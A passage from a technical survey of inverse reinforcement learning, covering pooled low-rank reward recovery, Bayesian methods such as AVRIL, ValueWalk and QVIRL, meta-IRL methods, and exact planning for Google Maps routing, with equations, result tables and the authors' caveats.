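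The problems were a grid of four rooms with coloured objects to collect, a motorway with several lanes, and the recommender system. Tran and colleagues increased the number of agents N from eight to 128 while keeping k at four. The pooled method's computing time grew roughly as N^0.21, so 16 times as many agents took about 1.8 times as long. Running GenPQR separately for each agent took time roughly proportional to N. At 128 agents, the pooled method was about 13 times faster on the motorway, six times faster in the four rooms and four times faster on the recommender.

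It was also more accurate. The table shows the correlation between recovered and true rewards in states that the agent had never visited but other agents had, for 128 agents with 500 decisions each.

| Problem | Pooled method | GenPQR for each agent | IQ-Learn for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

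With only 100 decisions from each agent on the motorway, the pooled method's estimates still had a correlation of 0.84, compared with −0.10 for the separate GenPQR estimates. The true rewards in all three problems were weighted sums of four features, which suits a method with four shared functions. Tran and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real behaviour. Their guarantees cover the exact calculation in finite problems with known dynamics, but not the shortcut. The method requires a known discount factor, soft-optimal behaviour and one normalisation that holds for every agent.

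They tested transfer on the recommender by showing users less and less of their favourite topic. The pooled rewards produced the best policies, which did just as well when the change pushed users into states they had not visited before. With GenPQR and IQ-Learn, returns fell by about 17 percentage points of the best possible return for every additional 10% of time spent in such states.

This test required planning, because predicting what a user will do under new recommendations means solving the forward problem for the recovered reward. With 6,561 states, the recommender problem was small enough to solve exactly. Tran and colleagues did not run the test on the other two problems, partly because they would have had to plan approximately and could not have separated planning errors from errors in the reward.

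## Probability distributions over rewards, and networks conditioned on demonstrations

The methods of the last section use a convention, such as a known reward for one action, to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Bayesian IRL keeps all of these rewards and gives each a probability, as PolicyWalk did in 2007. For more than a decade, Bayesian IRL worked only in very small problems. Since then, researchers have found ways to calculate the probabilities with less computation, and others have trained networks that infer the reward of a new task from one or a few demonstrations.

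### What a distribution adds

In the two-state problem, suppose the observer has independent normal priors for x and y, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on y − x. If this difference is 1, the observer can learn it from unlimited demonstrations, but x + y stays as uncertain as it was at the start. The posterior for y then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If a third state with a known reward of 0.5 became available, the observer would give even odds that the agent prefers it to R. A method that returned only x = 0, y = 1 would predict with full confidence that the agent stays in R.

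A distribution over rewards represents the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. The remaining spread comes entirely from the prior. If the observer had started with standard deviations of 10, the posterior for y would have a standard deviation of 7.1 after the same unlimited demonstrations.

An estimate of how uncertain each reward is helps a machine that has to act on those rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small grid in which a learner knows every reward except that of one tile. The short route to the goal crosses this tile, and the single demonstration doesn't show whether the tile is good or bad. Under the posterior mean, the short route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the learner subtracts two standard deviations from each uncertain reward, the short route is worth only 2.7, so the learner takes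 the detour.

A distribution also shows where more demonstrations would help. In a grid example from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), uncertainty about the reward was greatest in the states the expert had visited least.

### Why sampling stayed in tiny problems

PolicyWalk needs the optimal Q-values for every reward it tries. Computing them takes a fraction of a second on a small grid, but Chan and van der Schaar point out that training a deep Q-network for a single reward can take hours, and sampling would repeat the training thousands of times. At two hours each, 5,000 rewards would take more than a year. Each step starts from the previous one, so the work is hard to divide among computers.

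PolicyWalk also moves in small random steps, so successive samples are nearly identical. Ramachandran and Amir's bound on the number of steps does not apply if there are infinitely many states.

### Borrowing the likelihood from other tasks

One way to avoid planning during sampling is to do it all beforehand. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from demonstrations by agents whose rewards are known. An analyst can produce these by choosing rewards, planning for each and simulating the behaviour. In a 2025 revision, the demonstrations come from earlier tasks. In medicine, for example, doctors' notes may state what a treatment was meant to achieve.

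If the j-th entry in the collection is the action aⱼ in state sⱼ by an agent with reward Rⱼ, the method estimates the likelihood of a new demonstration as

P(s,a|R) ≈ Σ over entries j of wⱼ(R) × K((s,a), (sⱼ,aⱼ))

K is a kernel, a function that is large when its two arguments are close together. The weights wⱼ(R) add up to 1 and are larger for entries whose reward is closer to R. This is kernel density estimation. It amounts to assuming that agents with similar rewards behave similarly.

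Suppose the collection for the two-state problem contains two agents. The first has x = 0, y = 1 and switches out of L 71% of the time. The second has x = 1, y = 0 and switches out of L 29% of the time. For the candidate x = 0.25, y = 0.75, a Gaussian kernel of moderate width gives the first agent 73% of the weight, so the estimated probability of switching is 60%, close to the correct 61%. For the candidate x = 0, y = 5, nearly all the weight goes to the first agent, so the estimate is 71%, but the correct probability is 99%.

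The known rewards therefore have to cover the range of plausible ones, which becomes impossible as the number of reward parameters grows. With a separate reward for each of 25 states, even two possible values per state give 33 million combinations. On a 5 by 5 grid with three training rewards, Mandyam and colleagues obtained an average reward that led to the correct corner but was wrong in several other states. For a 10 by 10 grid, they reduced the reward to two weights, one for each coordinate.

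Their largest test was a simulator of sepsis treatment in which 46 measurements describe the patient. They compressed the measurements and the treatment into three features and learned a weight for each, using demonstrations from four tasks with known rewards. With fewer than 1,000 observations of the new task, policies based on the sampled rewards lost no more value than those of AVRIL, a rival method that did not use the training tasks, and in some cases lost less.

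Mandyam and colleagues also prove that, as both sets of demonstrations grow and the known rewards cover the space, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that produce the agent's behaviour. These include the true reward and every other reward that would produce the same behaviour.

### AVRIL: a reward network tied to a Q-network

AVRIL, the method that Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, replaces sampling with variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. An encoder network reads a state, or a state and action, and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the reward there. A second network holds a single estimate of the Q-values. Training adjusts both networks together to maximise, summed over the recorded transitions,

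log P(a|s,Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

where q is the encoder's distribution for the reward. The first term is the Boltzmann-rational probability of the expert's action, so on its own it would be behavioural cloning. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last is a soft constraint, which ties the networks together by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be likely under q. Neither network has to wait for the other to finish, so there is no planning inside the loop, and recorded transitions are the only data needed.

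Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to records of intensive-care patients. It predicted doctors' decisions on ventilation and antibiotics about as well as the best methods built only for imitation. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense, although nobody knows the doctors' true reward.

The weakness is the single set of Q-values. Many different Q-functions fit the demonstrations, each with its own reward, but AVRIL ties the reward distribution to just one of them. The objective shows the effect. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the Q-network implies a reward of 0. The encoder's best mean is then 0, and the terms that depend on its variance σ² are

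½(1 − λ) log σ² − ½σ²

When λ is below 1, this is greatest at σ² = 1 − λ. When λ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero. The number of demonstrations cancels out, so the reported uncertainty depends on the setting λ and not on the evidence.

Bajgar and colleagues observed a similar collapse, at smaller values of λ, on a 3 by 3 grid with a version of AVRIL that also uses the dynamics. With λ at 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where accurate sampling gave values between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states, and with λ at 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior.

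### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to sampling but changed what they sampled. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and obtains the reward from them by the inverse Bellman step, which needs no planning. In a finite problem with known dynamics, each step

1. proposes a new list of Q-values;
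2. computes the reward they imply, R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′);
3. multiplies the prior probability of that reward by the probability of the demonstrations under the Q-values, with a correction for sampling one quantity while the prior describes another; and
4. accepts or rejects the proposal according to the result.

Each of these calculations has a simple derivative once a smooth function replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible values. The table gives the seconds of computing per effective sample, which is a sample as informative as an independent draw. The middle row is a version of PolicyWalk with the same gradient-based proposals.

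| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times faster than the original. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13, and avoiding planning accounts for the remaining factor of about 24. On the smallest grid, where the comparison was possible, the two methods' samples had the same distribution.

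The posterior also included a second explanation of the expert's behavior, which a single estimate would have hidden. The expert in these grids walked to a corner with a reward of 10, where the task ended. Some samples gave this corner a mildly negative reward, always together with negative rewards elsewhere, because an agent penalized in every state also has reason to end the task quickly.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that computes the Q-values. On three standard control problems, including LunarLander, it reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. But it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues therefore see it partly as a reference for checking faster approximations.

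### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines AVRIL's variational inference with ValueWalk's focus on Q-values. It learns a joint normal distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. For each state and action, a network returns a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers). Q-values with closer embeddings are more strongly correlated.

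The correlations matter because behaviour reveals differences between Q-values much better than their overall level. Suppose two actions' Q-values each have a standard deviation of 5. If they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 7.1, and the observer hardly knows which action is better. With a correlation of 0.98, the difference has a standard deviation of only 1. QVIRL can therefore represent an observer who is sure of the agent's choice but unsure how good the agent's situation is.

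Each round of training goes through the following steps:

1. Compute the means, standard deviations and correlations for a batch of transitions.
2. Compute the probability of the expert's actions, averaged over the uncertainty in the Q-values.
3. Approximate the value of each next state, which is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, by a normal distribution.
4. Subtract γ times this value from the Q-value of the current action, which gives a normal distribution for the reward.
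5. Adjust the network to make the expert's actions more probable and to bring the reward distribution closer to the prior.

The average in step 2 has no exact formula. For two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ on average, with variance v, QVIRL uses

P(better action) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

where β plays the same role as α in PolicyWalk. With β = 1 and Δ = 2, the probability is 88% if there is no uncertainty and 74% if the difference has a standard deviation of 3.

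Step 3 is also approximate, because the maximum of normal variables is not normal. QVIRL uses a method Charles Clark published in 1961, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. Using only the action with the highest mean would underestimate the maximum. For two independent normal Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 rather than 0.

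In a finite problem with known dynamics, Bayes' theorem sets the weights of the likelihood and the prior. With continuous states, QVIRL covers only a sample of transitions, so it needs a weight λ to balance the two. Bajgar and colleagues recommend supplementing the expert's transitions with some from the learner's own practice or from other records, because otherwise the distribution is untrained where uncertainty matters most.

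### How good QVIRL's distributions are

Bajgar and colleagues tested the intervals on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They gave AVRIL the dynamics, which its original version does not use, and chose the best λ for it on separate grids. The table shows how often the true reward lay inside each method's 90% interval, and the return of two policies on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the method's posterior.

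| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Return, policy for the average reward | Return, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward as often as they should, while AVRIL's were far too narrow. This is good evidence for QVIRL's approximations, but the test was favourable because the true rewards were drawn from the prior and the method was given the expert's β. Under those conditions, 90% intervals taken from the prior alone, ignoring the demonstrations, would also have contained the true reward 90% of the time. The average log-density of the true reward, a measure that also favours narrow intervals, was −2.44 for QVIRL and −2.43 for ValueWalk. The prior alone would score about −2.52, so 25 steps of behaviour had revealed little about most of the 64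 rewards, though enough to choose good actions.

Over the worst 10% of rewards in ValueWalk's posterior, QVIRL's cautious policy averaged 49.7 and its ordinary policy averaged 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The policy that was optimal for the true reward averaged −4.1 by the same measure, because it crossed states that the demonstrations gave no information about.

The uncertainty was more useful for choosing demonstrations. In the grids, the learner could request demonstrations from up to 30 starting states, selected as those expected to be most informative about the reward. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. On LunarLander, Bajgar and colleagues let QVIRL choose among 100 starting states, and it learned much faster than with random choices. Sampling methods are too slow for this on LunarLander, and AVRIL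 lacks the distribution over Q-values that the usual rules for choosing demonstrations require.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations per Atari game, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn and 19.1 and 597 for behavioural cloning. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

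The other Atari measure was the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in held-out games. On Pong it was −2.1 for QVIRL and −12.4 for IQ-Learn, and on Space Invaders it was −5.2 and −9.0. IQ-Learn's lower figures mean it was often confident and wrong. But if these are averages per action, giving Pong's six actions equal probability would score −1.8, so QVIRL's predictions were poor too. Neither measure shows how accurate the learned rewards are, and Bajgar and colleagues did not compare them with the games' own scoring.

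### Learning the prior from other tasks

When the demonstrations fit several reward functions equally well, the prior determines which are more probable, but a prior is hard to write by hand when the states are images. QVIRL's Atari prior assumes that similar screens have similar rewards. Bajgar and colleagues measured similarity by a mix of image patches, motion, overall layout and raw pixels, and chose the weights separately for each game.

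Experience with related tasks can supply a prior instead. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot in a house. Its destination changes from task to task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. Their method, MandRIL, learns starting weights θ for a reward network from which a few demonstrations of a new task lead quickly to a good reward. It minimises

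Σ over training tasks i of Lᵢ,test( θ − α∇Lᵢ,train(θ) )

Both losses are the negative log-likelihood of maximum-entropy IRL, computed on two separate sets of demonstrations of task i, and α is the size of the gradient step. For each task, MandRIL adjusts the weights to fit the first set and checks how well the adjusted reward predicts the second. It then changes θ to improve that prediction across tasks.

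θ acts as a prior because the number of gradient steps is limited. In the simplest case, a single weight with a quadratic loss, one step can give the new weight (1 − α)θ + αm, where m is the weight that best fits the new demonstrations. If α is 0.3, the new weight is 70% θ, which reflects past experience, and 30% m. A normal prior centred on θ would produce the same kind of average, though the correspondence is only rough in a deep network.

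Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on maps made of image tiles. In each task the agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer some kinds of ground to others. The learner saw demonstrations in one layout and was tested in another, so memorising the route did not help. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even when the objects were new to it. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, starting from random weights, needed about 20 demonstrations to match it.

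Two networks that took the demonstrations as an extra input, instead of adapting by gradient steps, did well in the original layouts but badly in the new ones. Training one reward on all the tasks and then fine-tuning it worked worse than training from random weights. A reward trained on all the tasks reflects what they have in common on average, which can be a poor starting point for any one of them.

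A harder test used first-person images from simulated houses. MandRIL trained on 1,004 tasks and then received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often the best policy for the learned reward succeeded.

| Method | Fetch an object, known houses | Go to a place, known houses | Fetch an object, new houses | Go to a place, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
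| Maximum-entropy IRL from random weights | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL before seeing the demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Learning a prior improved results by eight to ten percentage points on the harder task and by one to three on the easier one. But MandRIL needs more computation for planning, because it has to plan exactly for every training task, twice in each round, and differentiate through the result. This restricts it to finite problems with known dynamics.

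### PEMIRL: inferring the task from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removed both restrictions by building on adversarial IRL. In its method, PEMIRL, an inference network q(m|τ) maps a demonstration τ to a probability distribution over a context m, a short description of the task. The reward f(s,a,m) and the policy π(a|s,m) both take m as an input. After training, PEMIRL can infer m from a single demonstration of a new task, which gives a complete reward function.

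The training demonstrations come from many tasks, and nobody has to label which is which. In each round, PEMIRL

1. infers contexts from a batch of demonstrations;
2. runs the policy in a simulator with those contexts;
3. updates the reward with a discriminator, as in adversarial IRL;
4. adjusts the inference network and the reward so that the context is easier to recover from the policy's behaviour; and
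5. improves the policy.

Without step 4, the reward could be an average over all the tasks that doesn't depend on m. The step maximises the expected value of log q(m|τ), where τ is behaviour produced for context m. This raises a lower bound on the mutual information between m and τ, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Suppose half of the tasks are to reach L and half to reach R. If the reward doesn't depend on m, the behaviour is the same for both tasks, and the inference network can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, so the expected value is log 0.5 = −0.69. It approaches 0 when the reward depends on m correctly.

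On new tasks with the original dynamics, PEMIRL's policies were about as good as those of methods that learn only to imitate. For example, when a simulated ant had to walk forwards or backwards, depending on the demonstration, PEMIRL scored 846, the best imitation method 872 and the expert 969.

The reward made a difference when the dynamics changed. Yu and colleagues showed the learner one demonstration of a new task, then moved a barrier in a maze or disabled two of the ant's legs.

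| Policy | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331 |
| Trained again on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 153 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −47 |
| Trained again on the reward from ordinary adversarial IRL | −29.1 | −76 |

On the ant, the retrained policy reached 46% of the expert's score from a single demonstration. Adversarial IRL failed on this test because it merged the different tasks into one reward. It had reached 41% in Fu and colleagues' similar test, where all the demonstrations came from one task.

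### What these networks need, and where they fail

MandRIL and PEMIRL both need demonstrations from many related tasks, and both assume the new task comes from the same distribution. PEMIRL also needs a simulator during training and again to train a policy for new dynamics.

A learned prior can mislead on tasks outside the training family. PEMIRL's ant learned only from walks forwards and backwards. If someone demonstrated a sideways walk, the inference network would still return a context, and any context gives a reward that PEMIRL has already learned to represent. More demonstrations of the same walk would not help while the weights stay fixed, and the result may not show that anything is wrong. MandRIL can move further from its prior because it adjusts the reward network itself. Its results kept improving for up to 20 gradient steps on a new task, although training had used only one. But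 as it takes more steps, the prior contributes less and MandRIL needs more demonstrations.

The 2025 version of kernel density IRL uses known rewards for the training tasks. This removes one source of error, because ambiguity in rewards inferred by IRL would carry over to the new task. The new task's reward still has to resemble the training rewards.

Tran and colleagues object that methods such as PEMIRL depend on a simulator and adversarial training, and offer no guarantee when some tasks' demonstrations leave out part of the state space. Their own low-rank method, from 2026, fits only k new weights to a new agent's recorded choices. These weights play the role of PEMIRL's context. The method has a similar limit, because it needs new functions for an agent whose choices do not fit the shared ones.

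## Exact planning on a road network of 200 million states

Most methods described so far handle large problems by giving up exact planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) kept exact planning and ran versions of the classical algorithms on a map of the world's roads with 200 million states. They wanted to suggest the routes travellers prefer, which depend on distance, hills, safety and road conditions as well as travel time.

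### Why roads suit exact planning

Each state in their MDP is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The map supplies the dynamics because it shows where every turn leads, and the model treats that outcome as certain. A segment typically has fewer than ten exits, so planning takes little computation, as in Pittsburgh. One sweep over the whole world takes at most about 2 billion operations.

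A trip ends at its destination, where the reward is zero. All other rewards are zero or negative, so their sizes can be treated as distances, and the best path is the shortest one. Dijkstra's algorithm finds it by working outwards from the destination, always fixing the value of the nearest remaining segment. It fixes each segment's value once, whereas Bellman updates sweep over all segments until the values stop changing. Transport researchers use closely related route-choice models, and *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) attributes their efficiency to the same shortest-path structure.

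Each destination creates a slightly different MDP, which is a good reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. The reward needs one number per turn, whatever the destination, while a table of policies would need an entry for every combination of turn and destination, making it 200 million times larger. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google computes the learned rewards of all segments once, stores them and answers each request with a fast graph search.

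The map also splits into regions. IRL has to cover all reasonable routes between a trip's origin and destination, so according to Barnes a region cannot be smaller than a metropolitan area. Barnes and colleagues assigned each demonstration to one region and trained a separate reward model for each region in parallel. The regions had roughly 200,000 to 1.6 million states, so the largest was about five times the size of the Pittsburgh network of over 300,000 states that Ziebart and colleagues used in 2008. Accuracy hardly depended on a region's size, although smaller regions trained faster.

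The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A problem described by 28 yes-or-no features has 268 million states, only a third more than the road network, but it may not split into regions. If its actions have random effects, Dijkstra's algorithm does not apply either. The method used on the road network also could not learn how to change lanes in traffic, because its model uses fixed travel times estimated from past traffic and does not include other drivers who react.

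### Compressing the graph

The program stores a region's rewards in a rectangular array, with a row for each segment and a column for each exit. A single junction with nine exits would make every row nine columns wide, and most of those cells would be empty. Barnes and colleagues shrank the array in two ways:

- Splitting replaces a state that has many exits with several states that have fewer.
- Merging combines a segment that has only one exit with the next segment and adds their features together.

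In nine test cities, splitting reduced the average width from 4.9 columns to 3 and added less than 1% more states. Merging removed about a third of the states. Together they made training 2.7 times faster and left accuracy almost unchanged. Merging is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of features. It is approximate if the reward is a neural network, because the network's output for the summed features generally differs from the sum of its outputs for the original states.

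In the first test city, Bekasi in Indonesia, a format that left out all the empty cells was 50 times slower. Graphics processors probably handle regular arrays much better.

### A better start for the maximum-entropy pass

The backward pass of maximum-entropy IRL computes the sums Z_s over all paths from each state s. Each sweep carries information one segment further from the destination. The average car trip in Google's data covers about 100 segments, so the pass needs at least 100 sweeps to reach the start of such a trip.

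Barnes and colleagues' version, MaxEnt++, runs Dijkstra's algorithm first and starts each Z_s at the exponentiated reward of the best path. If three paths lead from s to the destination, with rewards of −1, −1 and −2, then Z_s is 0.87. MaxEnt++ starts at 0.37, whereas the original method starts at 0. The new starting value never exceeds Z_s, because it is one of the positive terms that add up to Z_s. The change made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

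A better starting point does not help if Z_s is infinite, which can happen because drivers can go round in circles, making the number of possible paths unlimited. Suppose every segment has two exits that do not lead straight to the destination, each with a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n steps without arriving, with a combined weight of (2e⁻ᶜ)ⁿ. This weight shrinks as n grows only if c is above log 2, or about 0.69. If c is 0.5, it grows by 21% with every extra step. A discount factor below 1 would prevent this, but the route model has none.

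Barnes and colleagues prove that, in general, the matrix of exponentiated rewards between non-destination segments must have a largest eigenvalue below 1. In training, they saw sudden jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and they controlled these by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes the same problem in the transport researchers' models, where the standard estimation algorithm often fails to find valid values if the parameters are small.

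Two attempts to speed up the calculation with standard numerical software failed. The backward pass is equivalent to power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeated multiplication. Arnoldi iteration, a more sophisticated way to find eigenvectors, was too inaccurate here. With a reward of −1 per segment, a single path of 50 segments contributes only about 2 × 10⁻²² to Z_s. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ is negligible near the destination, but 50 segments away it is far larger than the value itself, and the driver's choice depends on the ratios between such tiny values. Some computed values were even negative. Power iteration avoids the problem because it can work with logarithms throughout.

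The other attempt solved the forward pass directly as a system of linear equations. This was faster on artificial street grids with up to about 10,000 states but gave no benefit on larger ones.

Barnes and colleagues also considered learning to choose among the roughly five routes that Google Maps already proposes for a trip. This would have taken much less computation, but they rejected it because the route the driver took is often not among them.

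### Planning in detail for H steps

Their main new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), uses a stochastic policy for the next H steps and the best path after that. For each demonstration, it

1. runs Dijkstra's algorithm to find the reward of the best path from every segment to the destination;
2. applies H rounds of the soft Bellman update to these values, which gives a stochastic policy;
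3. starts from each segment of the driver's route, follows the stochastic policy for H steps and then takes the best path to the destination;
4. repeats step 3 with the driver's actual turn as the first move; and
5. adjusts the reward to favour segments that appear more often in step 4 than in step 3.

Three older algorithms are special cases of RHIP. With H = ∞, RHIP is maximum-entropy IRL. With H = 1, it uses Ramachandran and Amir's model of a Boltzmann-rational agent, but estimates a single reward instead of a distribution over rewards. With H = 0, it is maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich introduced in 2006. That method adjusts the reward until the demonstrated route beats all others by a margin. It is fast because each update needs only the best path, but it performs poorly with noisy behaviour.

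H sets how far ahead RHIP counts alternative routes. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. If the shared road divides at the driver's fifth decision, RHIP gives the separate route a probability of one half when H is between 1 and 4, as the Boltzmann-rational model does, and one third when H is 5 or more, as the maximum-entropy model does.

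A short horizon can cause distortion in Xu and colleagues' method for robot control. RHIP is less prone to this because it uses the best path to include the destination's value when it evaluates the driver's current position.

Of the horizons tested, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan this way, considering all the nearby options and only roughly estimating the rest.

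*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning horizon vary with the current state. The researchers recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing data from 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. They trained policies that shared one reward but looked different distances ahead, then fitted a network that weights these policies according to the state. On new episodes, the weighted mixture correctly predicted 64.7% of participants' actions when crossing and 71.8% when overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for ordinary adversarial IRL. This improvement does not prove that people change how far they look ahead, because a mixture of policies is also more flexible than a single one.

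### How much the routes improved

Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from the same two weeks. They compared three kinds of reward: a weighted sum of features with 3,900 parameters worldwide, a neural network with 144,000, and a reward that gave every connection between segments its own parameter, 360 million in total. They usually added the third kind to the neural network. The table shows how often in the nine test cities the best route under each learned reward exactly matched the driver's.

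| Planner | Weighted sum | Neural network | Network plus a parameter per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 50.3% |

The fastest route matched the driver's route 40.3% of the time. Google's existing method, which adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, reached 42.7%.

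Training the largest model on the whole world with RHIP took 1.4 GPU-years. It raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The average overlap with the driver's route rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For two-wheelers, such as scooters and mopeds, exact matches rose by 24.1%. Barnes's announcement also calls that gain global, but it comes from the nine cities, because worldwide data on two-wheelers were not available.

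RHIP contributed little of this improvement. Barnes and colleagues report that it beat the next-best IRL method by 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. In percentage points, the differences were 0.23 and 0.18, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122, so neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. They argue that the test is conservative because all the methods were tested on the same trips. Adding a parameter for each connection gained about four percentage points with every planner.

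No later study appears to have matched this scale. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still listed the road-network study among the large-scale applications of IRL, beside a study of taxi trips. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), from the same month, reviews research on how people choose routes and daily activities. Its summary of the main transport studies includes no later one on a network of comparable size.

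### What the learned reward contains

The parameters for individual connections improved predictions partly by correcting mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. IRL learned a large positive correction for that segment, which fixed the route. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a road with flexible posts across it as open to cars, and IRL learned a large negative correction.

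Both corrections compensate for the map's errors about the dynamics rather than describe a preference. Nottingham's drivers do not enjoy passing the gate more than taking other roads. Correcting the error through the reward is harmless while nothing changes, but if someone closed the gate, the learned reward would still favor the road until new trips or a corrected map reversed the effect. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

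Their main measure could not detect this because they split the trips by date, so the validation trips used the same road network, with the same errors, as the training trips. Exact matches also don't depend on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best route unchanged. With only the parameters for individual connections, RHIP matched 49.3% of routes, almost as many as the full model. But it gave the drivers' actual routes far lower probabilities, with an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7, compared with 2.9 for the full model.

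The learned reward transfers well to new destinations, which matters most for the application, but less well to new regions. When Barnes and colleagues tested models from five regions in the other regions, accuracy fell by 2.5% on average, and a model trained in Barcelona lost 9.1% in Syracuse, New York. They attribute the losses to local preferences, but local differences in road data could also cause them.

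The demonstrations may also be biased, because they come from people who were using Google's navigation. A driver may follow the suggested route more out of trust in the app than a preference for its roads. Tran and colleagues similarly object that a platform selected the observed routes, so the routes may not reveal the population's preferences. They also point out that the evaluation is proprietary. Outsiders cannot repeat it because Google cannot release the trips for privacy reasons.

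Tran and colleagues show that a flexible reward can fit behavior that has many possible explanations. A commuter who avoids a toll road may dislike the price, or may have to reach a school by a deadline, lack access to a vehicle or not know about the road. The commuter may also be avoiding congestion, or a gap in the GPS record may make a direct trip look like a detour. All of these explanations fit the same recorded trip, but they imply different responses if the toll is abolished. To predict traffic after such a change, a planner would also have to recompute travel times as other drivers switched routes, whereas Google's model holds travel times fixed.

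## How much data reward recovery needs as the state space grows

Barnes and colleagues learned from 110 million trips. Most observers have far fewer demonstrations, so it matters how fast the amount of data IRL needs grows with the number of states. That rate depends heavily on what counts as recovering a reward.

### Estimating the whole feasible reward set

Several rewards fit even unlimited data, so an algorithm that returns only one needs a rule for choosing it, such as Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins. A bound for that algorithm depends partly on the rule. In 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues targeted the whole feasible reward set instead and left the choice among those rewards for later. According to Lazzati and colleagues, this lets theorists analyse the difficulty of IRL itself.

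For an expert that acts optimally in every state, each reward in the set has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − g(s,a)

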